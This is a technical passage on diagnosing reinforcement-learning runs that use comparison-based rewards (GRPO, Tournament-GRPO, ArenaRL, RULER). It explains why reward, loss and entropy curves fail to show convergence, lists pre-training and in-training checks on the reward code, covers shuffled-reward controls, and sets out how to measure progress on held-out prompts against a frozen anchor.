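The training reward curve can't show convergence for most comparison-based rewards. It plots the average reward of the sampled answers at each step, and within-group win rates always average 1/2 if the judge names a winner in every comparison. The average can change under some other designs, but those changes don't reliably reflect quality.

### Three meanings of convergence

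People who say a run has converged may mean that the policy has stopped changing, that its answers have stopped improving, or that the judge can no longer tell those answers apart. These can happen at different times.

A policy can keep changing after its answers have stopped improving. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, the policy circles among A, B and C without settling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a more ordinary case, in which a 7-billion-parameter model went through the same maths problems 20 times with right-or-wrong rewards. Its success rate levelled off early on validation problems but kept rising on the training problems. According to the paper, the later updates only narrowed the range of correct solutions the model wrote.

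A policy can stop changing while its answers could still improve, for example because the developer's schedule has reduced the learning rate to zero. If the judge can't tell the answers apart, a more accurate judge might still find differences worth learning from. With rank-based rewards, the policy may keep changing even when the judge can't distinguish the answers, because a guessed ranking produces advantages as large as those from a correct one.

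### What each design logs

In a round-robin, only ties can move the average away from 1/2. If a share t of the comparisons end in ties, and a tie earns nothing, the average reward is

(1 − t)/2.

If a tie scores 0, a rise in the tie rate from 10% to 30% lowers the average reward from 0.45 to 0.35. The policy's answers may simply have become more alike, perhaps because they are now all good, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that quality has declined. If a tie instead counts as half a win for each side, the average stays at 0.5.

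ArenaRL's evenly spaced rewards average 1/2 however many comparisons end in ties.

The average reward is different in a knockout. With eight answers and heats of two, one Tournament-GRPO tournament awards 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. After rescaling, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and four zeros, which average 7/24, or about 0.29. With heats of four and two winners per heat, the average is 3/8, and neither average can change during training.

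With several repeats, the average can change. If the judge makes no errors, the average is still 7/24, because the best answer wins every tournament and the worst never wins a match. If different answers win different tournaments, the highest total is lower, and dividing by it usually raises the average. If the judge only guesses, the average approaches 1/2 as the number of repeats grows.

Yang and colleagues published an example from step 451 of a Tournament-GRPO run that shows how large this effect can be. They ran two tournaments with heats of two, so an answer that won both would have had six points. The highest total in this group was three and the lowest was zero, so the tournaments must have had different winners, each of which lost its first match in the other tournament. The eight answers shared 14 points, so their average reward was 14/8 ÷ 3 = 0.58, twice the value for an errorless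 judge. If more and more groups looked like this during a run, the reward curve would rise even though the judge's verdicts were becoming less consistent.

RULER's scores have no fixed average, but they aren't tied to a fixed level of quality either. A judge that spreads its scores between the best and worst attempts may give 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to four poor attempts early in training and to four good ones later, which would leave the curve flat. A judge that becomes more generous when all the attempts look competent would produce a rising curve. We can't tell from the log alone which way the judge is scoring.

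| Design, with K = 8 | Average reward | Standard deviation in a group | What can change the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin, ties count as half a win | 0.50 | Varies | Nothing |
| Round-robin, ties earn nothing | (1 − t)/2 | Varies | The tie rate t |
| Evenly spaced ranks, as in ArenaRL | 0.50 | 0.327 | Nothing |
| Tournament-GRPO, heats of two, one repeat | 0.29 | 0.351 | Nothing |
| Tournament-GRPO, heats of four, one repeat | 0.375 | 0.415 | Nothing |
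| Tournament-GRPO, heats of two, several repeats | 0.29 with an errorless judge | Varies | Disagreement between tournaments |
| RULER | Not fixed | Not fixed | Quality and the judge's use of the scale |

### Why the reward's standard deviation doesn't help

Guides to GRPO often recommend watching the spread of rewards instead of their average. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) calls the standard deviation of rewards within a group the most important metric for GRPO training, and its monitoring code prints a warning when the value falls below 0.05. This is sensible for right-or-wrong rewards, because a standard deviation near zero means that in most groups every response received the same reward, which provides no learning signal.

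With evenly spaced ranks and K = 8, the standard deviation is 0.327 at every step (0.350 in code that divides by K − 1), so the warning would never appear. He also lists a value that stays high as a sign that the model isn't learning to prefer high-reward answers. Every ArenaRL run would match that description, including the successful ones.

A Manning textbook chapter recommends a related measure, the standard deviation of the advantages, to see whether a usable learning signal remains. If GRPO divides by s, the advantages in every non-silent group have a standard deviation of 1, so the standard deviation for the whole batch depends only on the share of silent groups. If half the groups are silent, it is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Strict rankings never produce silent groups, so the batch standard deviation stays at 1 even if the judge is guessing.

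Raw win rates are more informative. If there are no ties, their variance determines the number of cyclic triples in a group. For K = 8, combining the cycle formula given earlier with the definition of the variance s² gives

T = 21 − 196s².

A strict order has no cycles and s = 0.327. A judge that guesses produces 14 cycles on average, which gives s = 0.19, and a value of 0.27 means about seven cycles. A developer who logs the variance before any conversion to ranks can therefore see whether the judge's verdicts are becoming less consistent, which may mean that it can no longer tell the answers apart. But the variance does not measure quality, since a judge that consistently prefers longer answers would also keep it high.

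### How policy updates change the reward of an unchanged answer

Suppose a developer keeps one travel plan and enters it into groups from three stages of training. To calculate its win rate, we can use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference in quality d into a probability of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

To keep the example simple, all the policy's own plans at a given stage are equally good. The saved plan is one unit better than the policy's plans at the early stage, equally good at the middle stage and one unit worse at the late stage.

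| Stage | Win rate of the saved plan | Average win rate of the other seven | Group average | Saved plan's advantage, without dividing by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 73% | 47% | 50% | +0.23 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Late | 27% | 53% | 50% | −0.23 |

Early in training, GRPO would make the plan more probable, and later it would make the same text less probable. This is reasonable, because by then the policy usually writes something better.

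Anyone tracking this one plan would notice the improvement, because the plan falls from 73% to 27%. The group average hides it, because the other seven plans gain whatever the saved plan loses. Ordinary training has no saved plan to track, since every answer comes from the current policy and is compared with other answers from that same policy.

With pointwise scores, the saved plan's advantage would fall in a similar way, but the log would show the mean rising.

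### What Tournament-GRPO's reward curve shows

Yang and colleagues state that their tournament reward curve is not a reliable indicator of convergence, because the set of answers compared changes with sampling, grouping and policy updates. They use the training reward only to check that the reward computation is working normally, and judge progress by scores on a separate benchmark, Deep Research Bench.

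Their conclusion is right, but the reason they give understates the problem. Changing opponents explain why the reward for one answer varies, but the average fails to rise because each tournament has a fixed number of points. In the run with heats of two and one repeat, the average tournament reward must have been 7/24 at every step, while the benchmark score rose from 32.1 before training to 42.4, 50.2 and 51.9 after the first, second and third passes through the data.

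The logged total can still rise, because it also includes the format reward. If a share f of the answers earn it, the average total in that run is

7/24 + f.

Suppose f rises from 50% to 100% early in training. The curve climbs from 0.79 to 1.29 and then flattens, as it might in a successful run with absolute rewards. But the climb shows only that the model has learned the format, and we can't tell from the flat part whether its reports are still improving.

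Learning the format is a real improvement, since the required structure includes searching the web and ending with a single final answer, but the model can finish learning it long before it writes good reports. Von Csefalvay recommends logging each component of a combined reward separately. This would prevent the misreading, because the plot would show the format component rising to 1 and the tournament component staying constant.

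Some published training curves for comparison-based methods plot benchmark scores instead of rewards. ArenaFlow (Zhang et al.) plots scores on the Open-Travel benchmark, where its method reaches 28.9 within 20 steps and finishes at 55.4, compared with 14.3 and 35.9 for ArenaRL. Both methods use evenly spaced ranks as rewards, so their average reward curves would both be flat at 0.5.

### Stopping at a plateau when the reward is absolute

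If a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the average reward is the success rate on the training prompts, so a plateau means that the success rate has stopped rising. In *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) propose using this plateau to decide when to stop training. They used low-rank adaptation to train two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on maths problems.

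All four reward curves had a similar shape. The reward rose slowly during the first tenth of training and quickly during the second tenth, and then levelled off. About 70–80% of the total improvement came before the plateau. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that training beyond 70–80% of one pass through the data brings negligible gains. Their stopping rule compares the recent change in the average reward with the change since the start:

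(average reward now − average reward k steps ago) / (average reward now − average reward at the start) ≤ δ.

If the reward started at 0.25, was 0.74 k steps ago and is 0.75 now, the ratio is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02. With a threshold δ of 0.05, training would stop.

They also suggest that one formula may describe all GRPO reward curves:

R = R_steady · (1 − exp(−t / M^0.3)),

where t is the training step, M the model size and R_steady the final reward. This formula doesn't contain the slow start that they describe. It rises fastest at the first step and looks S-shaped only when the steps are on a logarithmic axis. Four models and one dataset are also little evidence for a general law.

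More importantly, the study measured only the training reward, not performance on held-out problems. It therefore shows that a developer can save computation without losing much training reward, but not that the resulting model is equally good at new problems. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that reward curves often level off well before the policy has fully converged.

Other experiments show that held-out performance can level off earlier or later than the training reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trained on a single maths problem reached its maximum training accuracy before step 100. Its average result on test problems improved by another 3.4% after that plateau, between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, the improvement after the plateau was 9.9%, between steps 500 and 2,000.

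The same paper found the opposite with about 1,200 training problems. Training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test performance didn't improve significantly after step 1,000 and began to fall before training accuracy levelled off.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary GRPO reached much higher training rewards than a variant that periodically filtered the changes to the model's weights, but this advantage didn't carry over to test accuracy. So even with absolute rewards, the run with the higher reward curve may not produce the better model.

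Not all runs plateau early, either. *PRISM* (2026), which gave models additional training before reinforcement learning, found that many maths and coding benchmark scores were still rising after hundreds of reinforcement learning steps. By step 80 of an experiment in *Save Your Saturated Data*, periodic searches had found 443 more prompts that had begun to produce only correct answers, while accuracy on a separate maths competition, AIME 2025, had risen from 22% to 33%. The method kept such prompts useful by adding deliberately wrong answers, so ordinary GRPO might have gained less.

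A plateau is more informative alongside other measurements. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) recommends checking training reward together with performance on other tasks. If both are flat, the model has probably learned what it can from this stage, and more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, distinguishes a run that has used up its learning signal from one that has stalled. When the signal is used up, rewards still vary within groups, but their average is close to the maximum. In a stalled run, the rewards within each group become identical early in training.

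A strict ranking gives neither sign of convergence, because its groups are never unanimous and its average reward has no ceiling to approach. The stopping rule also fails, because its ratio is undefined (0/0) if the average reward is 1/2 at every step. With Tournament-GRPO's format reward included, the ratio could be computed, but the rule would stop the run soon after the model had learned the format.

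### Why the loss doesn't help

In most machine learning, the loss measures how wrong the model is, so a falling loss indicates progress. GRPO's loss is meant to give the optimiser a gradient that points in the right direction, and the loss value can be almost meaningless.

The formula multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. If the optimiser makes only one update per batch, both policies are the same when it computes the loss, so the ratio is 1. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that GRPO's objective then reduces to an average of the advantages minus a KL penalty. The loss is the negative of this. If answer i has nᵢ tokens and β is the strength of the penalty, it is

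loss = −Σ nᵢAᵢ / Σ nᵢ + β · KL.

The advantages in each group add up to zero, so if all the answers have the same length, the first term is zero whether the policy is good or bad. Its gradient isn't zero, because changing the policy changes the ratios, raising them for tokens with positive advantages and lowering them for tokens with negative ones.

When the lengths differ, the first term depends on whether better answers are longer. In a group of two with advantages of +1 and −1, if the winner has 600 tokens and the loser has 400, the term is −(600 − 400)/1,000 = −0.2. If the lengths are swapped, it is +0.2. A falling loss might therefore mean only that longer answers have started to win.

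The loss can confuse users because it can read zero while the policy is changing. In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, a user reported a loss of zero throughout training. A reply pointed out that the KL divergence was rising from about 0.0004 to 0.0006, so the policy was changing. Hugging Face's training library makes one update per batch by default, so the loss consists of little more than the KL penalty. It starts at zero and rises as the policy moves away from its starting point.

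More updates per batch let the ratios move away from 1, but the loss still doesn't measure progress. Von Csefalvay notes that it can fall, rise or oscillate in a healthy run. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trained a model to make slides, gives three reasons not to expect a steady decline: GRPO limits the size of each update, the advantages average zero at any level of quality, and each batch contains new answers. It recommends following the reward curve and the share of completed tasks instead. Task completion is useful with any reward, but the reward curve is useful only if the reward is absolute.

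The KL divergence in the log measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, but it can't show whether the answers have improved, and it can mislead about whether the policy has stopped changing. In the earlier cyclic example, the divergence from the first policy falls from about 1.0 at step 10 to 0.25 at step 15 because the policy has returned to writing mostly A. Comparing each checkpoint with a recent one would show that the policy is still changing.

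### Logging an absolute score as well

A developer can train on relative rewards and still log an absolute score that the update doesn't use. Choi and colleagues did this with GOPO, whose updates use only the order of the reward model's scores. At each step, the policy generated eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and they logged the average score. They also calculated the same average for prompts outside the training set.

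These curves could rise, unlike the average of the ranks. They also allowed a comparison with GRPO, which trained on the scores themselves. For the 8-billion-parameter model on summarisation, GRPO finished with a validation score of 21.44, which GOPO reached at step 100 of 200. GPT-5 compared summaries from these two checkpoints and chose GOPO's 52% of the time, so in this case equal scores corresponded to roughly equal quality as judged by a different model.

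The agreement was weaker for instruction following. GOPO's reward-model scores stayed above GRPO's throughout training, but the best checkpoints of both methods scored between about 0.78 and 0.785 on IFEval, a benchmark that uses code to check whether a model follows instructions. A clear gap in reward-model scores during training can therefore correspond to a very small difference in task performance.

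The score that Choi and colleagues logged also came from the reward model that ranked the answers. Training favours whatever that model scores highly, including any answers it overrates, so a rising curve partly shows that the optimiser is working. A separate scorer with no influence on the reward would give more independent evidence.

In a round-robin of eight answers, scoring every answer separately would add 8 judge calls to the existing 28. Scoring one randomly chosen answer from each group would add only one call and estimate the same average. With 128 prompts per step and a standard deviation of 0.1 across the batch, the standard error would be about 0.009. ArenaRL's judge already scores each answer during comparisons, so logging those scores would require no extra calls. But the judge is given two answers at a time, and the score for one may depend on the other.

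As described earlier, pointwise scores can stop separating better answers from worse ones. If most answers already score between 0.8 and 0.9, the reward curve may level off while side-by-side comparisons still show real differences, so a flat curve doesn't prove that quality has stopped rising. A rising curve is better evidence of improvement, but only by the scorer's standards and only on the prompts the curve covers.

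## Which checks show that the reward is computed correctly?

A round-robin average of 0.5 doesn't show how good the policy is, but an average of 0.46 indicates a fault in the code or the judge calls. Yang and colleagues use their training reward only to find such faults. Averages don't reveal some of the worst faults, so the first checks should come before training.

### Before training

The most useful test checks how the reward code scores answers of known quality alongside ordinary samples. For each of 20 prompts, the developer samples six answers from the starting policy, then adds a good answer, perhaps from a stronger model, and a deliberately damaged one. The code that will compute the training rewards then scores all eight. In a round-robin, this takes 20 × 28 = 560 judge calls, compared with 3,584 for one training step with 128 prompts.

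If the rewards were unrelated to the answers, the damaged answer would come last in one in eight groups, or an average of 2.5 of the 20 groups. It would come last in seven or more groups by chance in fewer than 1% of such tests. A working reward should place it last in far more than seven groups, because the developer can make the damage as obvious as necessary.

If the damaged answer usually comes first, the code probably ranks in the wrong direction. If it comes last only about one time in eight, the code may be matching rewards to the wrong answers. Tournament-GRPO shuffles the answers before every round, so an error in tracking their order would cause this fault. Checking the average reward can't detect it, because each group still contains the same eight rewards.

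Replacing an answer with one written for another prompt tests whether the judge receives the right prompt, and giving an answer a nonsensical ending tests whether the judge's input includes the whole answer. The damaged answer should be about as long as the answers it is compared with, since the judge might otherwise reject it just for being short.

Knockouts need a stricter threshold. With heats of two and one repeat, four of the eight answers get a reward of 0, so the damaged answer ties for last place half the time by chance. To be equally convincing, the result must show the damaged answer tying for last in at least 16 of 20 groups.

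OpenPipe's example with three responses to a request for a joke is a small version of this test. OpenPipe also provides a debug setting that prints the judge's explanation for each score, which helps to show whether the judge misread the task or judged the responses poorly.

After this test, the developer can swap the order of the answers to measure position bias and repeat identical calls to measure the judge's consistency. RULER stores judge responses on disk to save calls, so a repeated request may return the stored response and make the judge look perfectly consistent. The developer should clear the stored responses before repeating the calls.

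Passing these tests shows only that the reward can detect large differences, not the smaller ones between the policy's own answers.

Simple reward functions need to be tested with planted answers too. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the company's TRL library, includes an example that trains a model on maths and coding problems with a separate reward function for each. The dataset labels the coding problems "code", but the coding function checks for "coding", so it returns no reward for any of them. TRL ignores missing rewards by design, because a maths function can't score a coding problem. A planted correct program would expose the mistake immediately, because it would receive no reward.

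### During training

Once training starts, the developer can compare the logged rewards with the values that the design fixes. Checking each group is more sensitive than checking the average. With evenly spaced ranks and K = 8, every group must contain 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, each exactly once. If the program mixes answers from two prompts when it forms groups, the batch average stays at 0.5, but some groups contain the same rank twice. The advantages in these groups still average zero, so checking for a zero mean, as the Manning chapter recommends, would not detect the error.

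Ties and unreadable verdicts need separate counts. If the software can't read 8% of the verdicts in a round-robin and gives neither answer a win in those cases, the average falls to 0.46, just as it would with 8% ties. If it counts every unreadable verdict as a win for the first answer, the average stays at 0.5, and the fault can't be detected without a count of unreadable verdicts.

Dropped groups can also go unnoticed. OpenPipe recommends a setting that removes a group from training if its judge call fails, so that a temporary fault doesn't stop the run. This does little harm if failures are rare and random. But if the judge fails mainly when the attempts exceed its input limit, the policy receives no training on tasks that need long answers. Comparing the prompts and answer lengths of dropped and retained groups would reveal this pattern.

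In a round-robin, retrying failed calls makes more sense than dropping the whole group. If each call has an independent 2% chance of failing, 43% of groups will have at least one failure among their 28 calls.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. It recommends reporting the rate of invalid responses and measuring the checker's errors on the policy's own answers at both the start and end of training. In one study it cites, a checker without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A developer should therefore repeat the planted-answer test with groups from later checkpoints.

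Format and comparison rewards should be plotted as separate curves. TRL automatically logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function. It also lets a reward function log additional metrics, such as the tie rate, and save extra information with each answer, such as the judge's raw verdict.

The same logged name can have different definitions across libraries and versions. TRL now computes reward_std over the full batch, whereas Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from March 2025 defined it as the average standard deviation within groups. Another library, Swift, uses the name for the within-group average. If all eight answers to one prompt are correct and all eight to another are wrong, the within-group value is 0, but the full-batch value is 0.5. Von Csefalvay's alarm at 0.05 would therefore not go off with TRL's current definition, although both groups are silent. TRL's frac_reward_zero_std,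 the share of samples in silent groups, would correctly be 100%.

The last check on the reward is its correlation with answer length, calculated within groups because some prompts need longer answers than others. A single group gives little evidence, because even if length has no effect, the correlation in a group of eight has a standard deviation of about 0.38. Averaging over 128 groups reduces this to 0.03, so an average correlation of 0.1 would be hard to explain by chance.

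A correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that the judge is biased, since a longer research report may be better. Truncation can also produce this correlation. von Csefalvay suggests comparing the rewards of answers that reached the length limit with those of answers that ended naturally. If the rewards differ greatly, the length limit is affecting what the policy learns.

### What changes in the policy can show

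Training logs also contain measures of the policy itself, including its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the starting model. If the policy gives a generated token probability p and the reference model gives it probability q, TRL's estimate for that token is

q/p − log(q/p) − 1.

The estimated KL divergence is 0 if the policy and the reference model both give a token a probability of 0.25, and 0.19 if the policy has raised that probability to 0.5. TRL averages the estimate over the generated answers, but logs it only if the KL penalty β is not zero. β is now zero by default, so a standard run has no KL curve. The developer can still calculate the divergence later by running both models on saved answers.

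A KL divergence that stays near zero suggests that the policy is hardly changing, perhaps because the learning rate is too low or the KL penalty is too strong. According to the Manning chapter, the penalty can also become the main source of the gradient when rewards vanish, and may then contribute to a collapse in training.

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

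H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. Falling entropy may mean that the policy has learned which answers work, or that it has collapsed into repeating one kind of answer. Fixed entropy thresholds are unreliable for detecting collapse. Von Csefalvay's example code warns of collapse below 1.0, but a policy that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have an entropy of only 0.69. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training.

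Clipping, one of the safeguards against oversized steps, applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved beyond a limit, such as 20%, GRPO ignores updates that would push it further in the same direction. A high share of clipped tokens indicates aggressive updates. Von Csefalvay considers 10–30% usually healthy, but this doesn't apply to TRL's default of one update per batch, where clipping has no effect. (TRL also logs completions/clipped_ratio, which is unrelated: it is the share of answers that reached the length limit.)

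A change in average answer length can be a sign that the policy is padding its answers or giving up early. TRL logs the average for all answers and for those that ended naturally. A large gap between the two means that many answers were cut off at the length limit.

Checking how similar the answers within a group are is especially useful with forced rankings, because these still produce a training signal when all eight answers are identical. Counting distinct answers or measuring how much their wording overlaps would reveal this collapse. Von Csefalvay uses the spread of answer lengths within a group as an easily computed substitute, although answers of equal length can differ completely in content.

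These measures can't show improvement because they don't measure answer quality. They can also change when the reward is pure noise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

### Training on random rewards

A control run with shuffled rewards tests whether the reward caused an improvement. The developer repeats the training with the same model, prompts and settings, but randomly shuffles the comparison rewards within each group. The average, range and standard deviation of the rewards stay the same, but an answer's reward no longer depends on the answer. If the control improves as much as the real run on a held-out test, the judge's verdicts did not cause the gain.

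Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that this can happen with right-or-wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with GRPO and several kinds of reward. Before training, the model had an accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table shows the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | An answer earned 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
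|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | It was correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | It matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A simulated coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contained a boxed result | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 eventually produced similar gains, though at different speeds. A probability of 0 changed nothing because every response got the same reward, so comparing responses within a group gave no training signal.

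The effect depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Correct rewards did clearly better.

Part of the explanation is that the model already had a habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, though it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. That is still below the 70.8% reached with random rewards, so more frequent use of code probably doesn't explain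 the whole gain.

Random rewards can strengthen what a model already prefers, even though every answer's expected advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token had an old probability of 0.9. Its probability can't rise by 20%, because that would exceed 1, but it can fall by 20%, to 0.72. Below 0.72, GRPO ignores updates that would lower it further and keeps those that would raise it. A token with an old probability of 0.1 can reach both limits, so clipping doesn't favour increases in the same way.

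When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps. Some of these runs still improved by chance, while others got worse. In the 2025 version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

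Others dispute this explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe two alternatives, and consider the question open:

- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- The strength of the starting model may matter more than clipping. One study found the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal, and also saw gains in models outside the Qwen family.

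The prompt also changes the effect of training with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results differed sharply, even though neither version contained a real problem. The paper therefore attributes the effect to the starting model and the information in its input.

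Some of the gain may not require training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat an untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. A fair comparison therefore needs a well-prompted untrained model as well as a random-reward run.

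Shao and colleagues also recommend a run with only a format reward. This check matters for Tournament-GRPO because all its training runs include a format reward. Yang and colleagues compare it with the untrained model, absolute scores and pairwise win rates, but these baselines don't isolate the effect of learning the format. One of their absolute-score runs scored 32.1 after the second pass through the data, the same as the untrained model. The format reward therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, although poor judge scores could have cancelled out a gain from the format. Keeping the format reward and shuffling only the tournament reward would isolate the effect of learning the format, preferably over several runs because single runs vary.

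If a run trained on the judge's real verdicts clearly beats one trained on shuffled verdicts, the verdicts have affected the result. They may still be wrong, because a judge that just prefers long answers could also produce a difference, especially if the same judge scores the final test.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The damaged answer usually comes first | The ranking is reversed | Run the code on a few invented verdicts |
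| The damaged answer's rank looks random | Rewards go to the wrong answers, or the judge doesn't see the full text | Follow one answer from the judge's input to its reward |
| The round-robin average is below 0.5 | Ties or unreadable verdicts count as losses for both sides | Count them separately |
| A rank appears twice in one group | The program has mixed answers from different prompts | Compare the prompt identifiers |
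| The optimiser receives fewer groups than the policy generated | The software dropped groups after failed judge calls | Compare the lengths of dropped and retained answers |
| The total reward rises early, then levels off | The policy has learned the format | Plot each reward separately |
| The reward correlates with length | Judge bias, truncation, or longer answers that are really better | Pad some answers without adding content, and score truncated answers separately |
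| The KL divergence stays near zero | A low learning rate, a strong penalty, or many silent groups | Check the settings and the silent-group rate |
| Entropy falls and the answers in a group become alike | Mastery of the task, or collapse | Read samples and run a held-out evaluation |
| The shuffled run improves as much as the real one | The gain comes from the format reward, the prompt or existing habits | Test a format-only run, better prompts and another model family |

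## How can progress be measured on held-out tasks?

A held-out evaluation measures every checkpoint against the same standard, on prompts that weren't used in training. The standard can be a saved set of answers, a program that checks results, a public benchmark or the judgment of human readers. Within-group win rates can't measure progress because the policy's opponents improve along with it.

### What has to stay the same

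To compare the scores of two checkpoints, the developer has to keep everything except the policy the same, including the prompts, the opponent's answers, the judge and its instructions, and the settings for generating answers. The opponent's answers should be saved and reused, because generating them again adds noise. If the judge model changes, the developer has to rescore the saved answers of earlier checkpoints with the new judge. An agent that searches the web also needs stored search results, since a later checkpoint might otherwise score higher only because better pages have appeared.

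A model's score on held-out tasks can change substantially with the random seed, sampling temperature and hardware. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models on maths problems with 20 random seeds each. On AIME'24, a competition with only 30 problems, a single model's success rate varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. Changing the sampling temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8.

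Some published gains disappeared when the evaluations were repeated under uniform conditions. Reinforcement learning had reportedly improved the Open-RS models by 10–15%. In the repeated evaluation, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points across seeds. Other gains didn't carry over to new problems. LIMR scored 30.7% on AIME'24, compared with 20.7% for its starting model, but on AIME'25 it scored 7.8% and the starting model scored 8.7%.

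Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small benchmarks. Averaging the runs reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but the score on a 30-problem benchmark still depends on which problems it contains.

### Win rate against a frozen anchor

The simplest fixed standard for open-ended tasks is a frozen anchor, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The anchor answers every held-out prompt once, and the developer saves the answers. The judge compares each checkpoint's answers with the saved ones. The anchored win rate is the share of comparisons that the checkpoint wins, with ties counted as half. Unlike the within-group win rate, it can keep rising above 50% as the policy improves.

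Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that all evaluation based on preferences should take this form. They set two conditions for a sensible measure. If the policy and the anchor each have only one possible answer, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer. If there are many possible answers, each must count in proportion to how often the model writes it, and the same goes for the prompts and the anchor's answers. They prove that only one family of measures meets both conditions:

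average of h(P(the policy's answer beats the anchor's answer)),

where h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The proof rules out some common alternatives, such as checking how well a model ranks pairs of old answers that it would rarely write itself. But it leaves the choice of h and the anchor open, and different choices can favour different policies. The proof covers only evaluations that use preferences alone. In the earlier example of price lookups, the win rate against an anchor that never looks up prices would rise to 60% while the average score fell from 0.80 to 0.53. A developer who has other information, such as a count of plans with serious errors, should use it too.

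### How many prompts a comparison needs

For a win rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

When a win rate is near 50%, its 95% margin of error is about ±5 points with 400 prompts and ±10 points with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts, so ±2.5 points requires 1,600.

These margins are wide compared with the gains between neighbouring checkpoints. If a checkpoint's true win rate is 55%, a test with 400 prompts will put it clearly above 50% only about half the time. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculate that a test needs 617 prompts to detect this advantage 80% of the time, even if the test is one-sided and there are no ties.

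Comparing two checkpoints by their win rates against an anchor is less precise than comparing them directly. Each win rate has its own error, so with 400 prompts the difference between them has a margin of about ±7 points, if the errors are independent. A direct match has a margin of ±5 points and needs half as many judge calls. The anchor is better for tracking a long run, but a direct match is better for deciding between two candidates.

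All these margins describe one trained model and don't measure how much the result would change if the developer trained it again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this by repeating a training recipe with new random seeds, which changed only the initial values of some added parameters and the order of the data. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that people usually report.

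Experiments by Zhang and Ranganath also suggest that training can be erratic. In one series, they changed only the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, the trained models beat the starting model 69%, 42%, 49% and 69% of the time. They recommend training with several seeds.

### Why a frozen anchor stops discriminating

Once the anchor loses nearly every comparison, further progress hardly changes the win rate. The table uses the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier to convert differences in quality into win rates. The last column divides the gain in win rate from one more unit of quality by the standard error of the difference between two tests with 400 prompts each.

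| Quality above the anchor | Win rate | Gain from one more unit | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 6.9 |
| 1 | 73% | 15 points | 5.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 points | 3.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 3 points | 2.3 |
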